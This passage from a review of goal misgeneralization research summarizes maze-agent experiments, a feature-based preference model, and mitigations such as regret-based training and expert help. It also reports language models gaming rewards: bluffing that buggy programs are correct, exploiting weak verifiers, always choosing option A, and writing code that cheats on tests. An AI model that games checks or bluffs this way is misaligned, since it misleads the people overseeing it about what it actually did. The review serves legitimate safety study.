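For example, if an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a plus sign 73% of the time, each difference in score is 1. The agent should then choose the cross over the plus sign 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, which followed several patterns:

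- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects.
- **Early goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.
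- **Shared features blocked new ones.** An agent trained on another red object before the red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

As a result, reversing the order of two goals could change the agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but otherwise had no strong effect. Brown and Young note that these patterns are consistent with loss of plasticity, the declining ability to learn described earlier.

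### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each of the others. There are four colours and six shapes, so the list has ten entries.
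2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, v = φ · Sw. The matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.
3. Calculate the probability that the agent reaches a goal that is alone in the maze, P = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
4. Adjust w by 100 steps of gradient ascent to increase P + τH(P), where H is entropy. The entropy term stops the value from growing without limit, and v settles at 1/τ.
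5. For a second training stage, start from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Predict the agent's choice between objects A and B. The probability of reaching A first is e^v_A/(e^v_A + e^v_B + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

If training includes a distractor, step 3 uses the formula from step 6. All agents share the same S, τ and starting value for w. Brown and Young chose these 57 numbers to make the predictions match the observed choices.

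Each stage adds only the value the goal still lacks and divides it among the goal's features. The table shows an invented case in which shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, features don't affect one another, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 3.

| Training (invented numbers) | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
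| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |

In the third row, training on the red diamond gives red a value of 1. The red cross then starts at 1 and gains only 2 more, of which 1.33 goes to the cross shape instead of the usual 2. The second stage doesn't reduce the diamond's value. This agent would choose a blue diamond about twice as often as a blue cross, even though it last trained on a cross. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic model of animal conditioning, predicts the same kind of blocking.

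The next table compares the method with simpler versions and with one that adds interactions. The numbers measure the distance between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

| Version | New training histories | Two-stage agents, after fitting to single-stage agents only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, without effects between features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
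| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based only on the last training stage are much worse, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects predictions for new training histories, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation, even though it can change an individual agent considerably.

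On the data used for fitting, the full method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. The method achieved about 89% of the improvement over treating all outcomes as equally likely that is possible for a model that adds separate values for colour and shape. A model with a separate value for every object could do better, so adding up features misses part of what the agents learned.

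The method also needs someone to list the relevant features in advance, which is easy for coloured shapes but hard for most real tasks. Brown and Young tested only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training.

### Do agents prefer colour or shape?

The studies seem to disagree, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the gem, which had the right colour, over the red line, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. The colour channels explain part of the difference. Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the line when it was green, so choosing the gem over a red line didn't mean they ignored shape. Brown and Young used red, blue and green objects that each occupied a single channel, which avoided the ambiguity of yellow.

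Brown and Young's result fits earlier findings that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, tend to classify objects by shape. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than single cases, such as the agent that preferred red objects to diamonds. Neither study supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape. The preference depends on which colours and shapes the designer uses and how the image represents them.

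### When the reward itself is flawed

Developers usually train language models on a large body of text, then on example conversations, then with reinforcement learning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that very different motivations could earn equally high reward during reinforcement learning. A model might want reward itself, want something that it can get only by doing well in training, or have a collection of narrow habits. Which motivation develops would depend partly on earlier training and on how simple each motivation is. The argument is theoretical and includes no new experiments.

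Some experiments on language models can't show which goal an agent learns when several fit the reward, because they involve reward hacking, where the reward itself favours unintended behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) constructs tasks in which a shortcut earns more reward than any strategy that follows the rules. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained with verifiable rewards exploited a weak checker by giving answers that depended on the names of particular objects instead of a general rule. These answers failed when the checker renamed the objects.

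In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examine how a flawed reward teaches a model to bluff. The model must say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, because the reward doesn't check it. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only with an input that exposes a bug. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average. With p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, bluffing on a buggy program earns 0.8, while an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average.

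No run that started with pr above b ended with the model mostly bluffing. When pr started just below b, the result depended on how fast the model improved. In a similar logic task with pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered after an early fall in honesty, because the model's honest attempts succeeded more often as training continued. All four runs that instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, ended in bluffing. These results give some support to the idea that the order of learning matters, but they don't show goal misgeneralization, because bluffs earned reward in training.

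### A correct reward that taught models to choose A

The closest experiment to the cheese in the corner is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with GRPO on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so although the rewards were accurate, a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

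They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, so size alone didn't determine which models learned the shortcut.

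Some models still worked out the right number and then chose the wrong option. In one example, a model correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. The table shows how often the reasoning contained the right number but the chosen option was wrong. For the last column, Mishra and colleagues gave the models trained on option A another 200 training steps with shuffled options.

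| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

The exact rates are uncertain. When another language model judged the reasoning, it put the rate for Qwen2.5-3B at 66% instead of 19.3%.

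The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training on shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After retraining on shuffled mathematics questions, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

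This is clear evidence that a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule, but the experiment made that rule very easy to learn. Training also began with a stage in which the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, which probably favoured the shortcut. The objection that "move right" is a habit and not a goal applies at least as strongly to "choose A".

### Searching the web because of an irrelevant tag

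In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a subtler case in agents that could search the web or run Python code. They trained the agents on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems and rewarded correct final answers. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it), so a test of final answers would not have revealed the problem.

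Placing tags that suggested code on the mathematics problems in training did not produce a similar increase in Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's skill at each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but it made little progress on mathematics. The meaning of the tag also mattered, because when they swapped the tags, code tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

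This is limited evidence about skill because there were only two tools, though it fits Langosco and colleagues' condition that an agent must first learn something that carries over to new situations. The reward scored the answers correctly but didn't penalize pointless searches. If the designer wanted the agent to avoid them, the reward left out part of the intended goal.

### The same fine-tuning can teach different values

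Supervised experiments provide more direct evidence that earlier stages matter. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese examples, so the examples strengthened whichever value the documents had described.

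The effect of the starting point can also be erratic. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same fine-tuning on insecure code to checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining. The fine-tuning made the model more likely to choose misaligned answers at some checkpoints and slightly less likely at others, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

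Training a model only on correct final answers can also teach it unwanted behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included a wrong test, and a prompt encouraging it to pass the tests by any means. They kept only the honest solutions, then trained the model on them without that prompt. It became more likely to write code that cheated on the tests. Half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so the model may have learned more from the reasoning than from the solutions. The same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before this training. The researchers distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the training and evaluation problems were of the same kind.

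### How strong is the evidence for language models?

There is little evidence that reinforcement learning with a correct reward gives language models unintended goals. The clearest cases are Mishra and colleagues' preference for option A and Yang and colleagues' unnecessary searches, and in both the researchers planted the misleading correlation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an experiment on AI systems that learned to convince human evaluators as an example of flawed goals, but its example of goal misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent.

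Reports of language models cheating on tasks don't fill this gap, because they often involve flawed rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also points out that people often don't distinguish the cheating from the motivation behind it. A model might cheat because it wants reward, wants to appear successful or has learned several separate habits, and each would lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

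Repeating the maze experiments on the largest models would be very expensive, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to train such a model hundreds of times with different seeds. Researchers who find an unintended goal in one model therefore can't easily tell whether the same training would produce it again.

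## Training methods that reduce goal misgeneralization

If the cheese is always in the corner of the training mazes, more exploration can't teach the mouse whether the designer wants it to reach the cheese or the corner. Two training runs with the same random seed, one rewarding the cheese and the other the corner, would produce the same mouse. Explore-Go adds exploration but leaves the cheese in the corner, so the designer has to place the cheese elsewhere in some training mazes.

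This is an inference from how the rewards work, not an experimental result, but two papers come close to stating it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that such mazes never give a mouse a reason to avoid the corner. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) concludes that a mouse will confuse the two goals unless the training data or the network changes. The argument doesn't hold when the goals differ somewhere in the training levels. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key earns no reward, so the agent's data contain evidence that keys are not the goal.

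### What makes a level distinguishing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner. A maze where walls enclose the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns nothing there. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but a distinguishing level doesn't penalize every mouse that heads for the corner. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a mouse that takes that route gets the cheese anyway, so training on that level doesn't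 push it to change.

The share of distinguishing levels is α during training and β afterwards. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Why a high average return isn't enough

Reinforcement learning normally tries to maximize the average return over the training levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns the best possible return in the other 99%. Even if it earns 0 in every distinguishing maze, its average falls short of the best by at most

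0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

In practice, training only gets close to the best policy. If it ends within ε = 0.01 of the best average return, it might produce the mouse that ignores the cheese. If 90% of the mazes this mouse meets after training are distinguishing, and its return is 1 below the best in each, its average return is 0.9 below the best.

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this example. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average training return but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and then loses more than βC. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, because it doesn't account for the network's tendency to learn some goals before others.

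### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Averaging hides the cost of ignoring the cheese. In a single distinguishing maze, the mouse's regret can be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore judge a policy by the level where its regret is highest, and look for the policy π that minimizes

max over levels θ of [best return on θ − return of π on θ]

This objective, called minimax expected regret, does not depend on how common each level is. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores badly whether the corner is the wrong destination in one maze in a hundred or one in a million.

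Their second theorem says that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of levels. With ε = 0.01, the proof runs as follows:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly.
2. That policy would have no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
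3. A policy within 0.01 of this has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level.
4. Its average regret over any mix of levels is therefore also at most 0.01.

Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix has a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible.

Choosing training levels by regret avoids unsolvable mazes, which the agent can't learn anything from. The best possible return on an unsolvable maze is 0, so the regret is 0 too. Choosing the levels where the agent's return is lowest favors these mazes instead. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80% of the mazes selected for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

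### What the proof assumes

This guarantee requires that the designer can train on distinguishing levels, that the reward on those levels is correct, and that the levels the agent meets later belong to the set the search covers. The search must also find the level where each policy's regret is highest. If it finds only levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the highest, the guaranteed upper bound on regret rises from 0.01 to 0.06.

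The first step of the proof fails if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some mazes the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes therefore scores the same on the objective as one that solves those mazes perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that then reduces regret on the remaining levels.

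The theorem also describes a policy that training may fail to reach. Whether real algorithms get close enough is a question for experiments.

### A teacher that looks for high regret

Unsupervised environment design trains an agent, called the student, through a game with a teacher that chooses its levels. The student is trained to earn a high return, and the teacher is trained to find levels where the student's regret is high. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain that this is also attractive for ordinary generalization because the student can solve every solvable level if the game reaches a point where neither side can improve and the rewards meet certain conditions.

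Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, so the share of distinguishing levels stays at α. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case of a teacher with no preference between levels.
- Prioritized level replay (PLR) also draws random levels, but it estimates the student's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096. In the version they used, the student learns only from levels in the buffer.
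- ACCEL does the same, but it also makes small changes to the levels the student has just trained on, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

PLR can replay only the levels it has drawn. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a random sample of 4,096 has about a 4% chance of containing one. Once ACCEL has found a maze with the cheese away from the corner, it can produce many more by changing the walls and the mouse's starting square.

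### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in 13 × 13 mazes, using three games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was in the corner, and in the second, it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, in which ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

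| Game | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomization needed | Results when training on high regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Depended on how the teacher estimated regret |

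Agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. The regret-based methods usually helped because the teacher selected distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would have.

ACCEL with exact regret values performed best. It worked in all three games whenever the original training levels included any that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal, even at a share of 0.001%. It failed when there were none, because its changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Another version could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and agents trained with it learned the intended goal even without distinguishing levels in the original set. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the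 teacher must be able to change the feature that goal depends on. For example, a teacher that can move only walls can't move the cheese out of the corner.

The thresholds vary between experiments. Langosco and colleagues largely prevented the failure in CoinRun with a share of only 2%, and the dish result depended on how the agent saw the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the agent a stack of grids, with six for the dish's position and only one for the cheese's, to encourage it to rely on the dish. When they used only one grid for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Extra grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

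Longer training helped domain randomization slightly, as the first theorem would suggest, since it should bring the average return closer to its maximum. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long per run, 80 minutes instead of 40, because the teacher has to try out levels that the student doesn't learn from. They still performed much better than domain randomization for the same computing time.

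The distinguishing levels don't always have to cover every case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also restricted the cheese in these levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the mouse with the cheese anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region, while the regret-based methods sometimes trained the mouse to go to the cheese.

They also tested trained mice in one maze, moving the cheese through 122 places. Mice trained with better methods reached it in more of those places, but some still failed in certain places despite finding the cheese elsewhere in the same maze. A high average score on distinguishing levels is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem's guarantee, which covers every level.

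### How poor regret estimates mislead the teacher

Exact regret is laborious to compute even in a small game. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level. Their more practical estimate was

highest return the agent has ever had on the level − average return of its current policy there

This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse with the practical estimate than domain randomization did. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent wastes time on keys in a level with ten keys and three chests, and has never opened more than one chest there. If it now opens one chest every time, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. On an ordinary level, it sometimes opens all three chests it has keys for but averages 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5 and the teacher would choose that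 level instead.

Chests are rare on the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. ACCEL did even worse than PLR in this game, apparently because its flexibility made it better at producing levels that suited the wrong estimate.

Other estimates avoid the need for a lucky episode. PAIRED, an older method, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns. Mead and colleagues instead use the student's own value function. Ignoring discounting, their starting point for a level without chance events is

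regret ≥ max over steps t of [reward so far + V(s_t)] − V(s₀)

Suppose a mouse starts in a state with a value of 0.2, picks up a key, reaches the right door, where the value is 0.8, and then wanders off. If those values are accurate, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.6 even though the mouse never opened the door. In experiments, an estimate based on this idea consistently outperformed the usual estimates, and it worked especially well in large mazes with a teacher that builds the level while the student explores it.

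Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve difficult new mazes, not whether they pursued the wrong goal. There are two reasons to doubt that their method would also reduce goal misgeneralization. First, a learned value function can fail to account for the same features as the policy. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the agent's value estimates, so the method might not detect a missed opportunity when the agent ran past one. Second, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid unsolvable levels. That would also exclude a distinguishing maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese.

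Another approach scores levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A distinguishing maze where the mouse gets the cheese by accident in 20% of attempts scores 0.16, while an ordinary maze where it succeeds 95% of the time scores about 0.05, so the teacher prioritizes the distinguishing maze. If the mouse never gets the cheese in the distinguishing maze, that maze scores 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

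They also argue that regret-based training should improve as AI does, because a more capable system can be better at finding useful training levels as well as learning from them. But finding better levels wouldn't help if the reward on those levels were wrong or missing.

### Finding the goal without new rewards

Designers may have access to unusual situations but be unable to score the agent's behaviour in them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) address this by keeping more than one hypothesis about the reward. They first trained an agent normally, with the coin always at the right end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information, and recorded the first 50 steps of each.

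Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at an image that each function scored highly and make a single yes-or-no choice to select the correct function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. A "prudent" agent instead maximized the average of the two functions, without human feedback. The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in new levels where the coin was placed randomly.

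| Agent | Reached the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| One answer from a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent's small advantage over the simple rule probably comes from avoiding monsters and holes. A single answer more than quadrupled that advantage. Armstrong and colleagues report only how often the agents reached the coin, so the remaining 28% could include deaths as well as coins the agent ignored.

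ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE generates its hypotheses, so other researchers can't easily check or reuse it. CoinRun is also an easy case because ACE has to compare only two goals. If many features correlated with reward in training, the right hypothesis might not be among those ACE generates.

Nait El Barj and Sautory used a language model's judgement in place of the missing reward. They trained a simulated mouse on mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, and paused training two-thirds of the way through 75 million steps. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo the mouse's routes and prompted it to identify how the mouse's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the response included the observation that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable as goals.

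The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it there, and formed 1,800 pairs of routes. GPT-4 chose the better route in each pair. Because it favoured whichever route came second, they asked it about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these answers and used it as the reward for the rest of the training, in the original mazes.

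The original cheese region ranged in size from 1 to 10. The new reward raised the test score at seven of these sizes, most at size 4, and matched ordinary training at the other three. At size 1, the cheese was always in the same place and the new reward did not help. This fits the earlier argument that a better reward can't separate two goals in mazes where they coincide. With large regions, the mouse learned a more general goal even with ordinary training, so there was less to improve.

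These results are modest evidence, because Nait El Barj and Sautory compared only one ordinary agent with one trained on GPT-4's preferences, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments show how much a mouse's goal can depend on the random seed. The reward model was also imperfect, because GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Still, GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so a supervisor may be useful even when it can't do the task.

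### Asking an expert for help

If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the agent could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent trained with the coin at the right end. Another agent, the expert, trained with the coin in random places. At any step of the test, the first agent could ask the expert which move to make next.

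Under the simplest rules, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when its policy entropy was high. With every such rule, it reached the coin more often than without help, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met a coin in the middle of the level, which was the unfamiliar situation.

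Trinh and colleagues then used a detector that flags observations unlike those seen in training. It worked better, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the screen. But asking for help at random times worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty. They suspect that random requests helped because they were spread throughout the level, so some came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin. The gain is therefore evidence that expert help is useful, but not that the agent could tell when it needed help.

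Trinh and colleagues achieved much better timing by training two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask the expert for help, which a designer could not normally do. Both did better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges.

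Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues had found that the coin slightly influenced their own agent, so "hardly represents" may be more accurate. Either way, an agent can't reliably detect that a coin is in the wrong place if its network barely represents coins.

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. It tested them in 19 environments where the agent had to handle unfamiliar tasks, so the study covers lack of skill as well as wrong goals. No method was consistently best, and all performed far worse than the best possible policy.

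Danesh and colleagues also wanted to choose a method before deployment, without access to the expert or the new tasks. They simulated deployment by training a deliberately weak agent on fewer levels and using the normal agent as its expert. This worked well enough for choosing among the candidate methods that the main problem was the simplicity of the candidates themselves.

### Reading the policy

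A designer could also inspect an agent's policy for the wrong goal before any test reveals it. This is difficult with a neural network, but the rules of a small decision tree are easy to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains such a tree with PPO. Earlier methods usually trained a network and then converted it into a tree, which often performed much worse than the network and so didn't accurately show what the network had learned.

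SYMPOL trains a decision tree to control an agent. One demonstration used DistShift, a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. The agent sees the 3 × 3 squares around it, and each branch of the tree tests whether a particular object is in a particular square. The trained tree consistently reached the goal, but none of its rules directed the agent there. They kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall, and stopped it from stepping into lava.

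When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from its decision tree. Policies that people can't read failed in the same way. The researchers then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, and the agent learned to recognize the goal and walk into it. From reading the tree, they knew what to change, but the fix was again to train on different levels.

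Marton and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. But an agent that gets stuck has also lost its competence, so the failure looks closer to overfitting by Langosco and colleagues' definition. The example still shows how someone can read a policy and find a false rule that they couldn't detect from the training score.

The approach requires a policy that is small enough to read and still good at the task. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average and did about as well as neural networks in several simple environments. But in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree scored −57 and a neural network scored 241. In a game with images, someone would also have to give the tree meaningful features, such as the coin's position, because a designer would learn very little from rules about single pixels.
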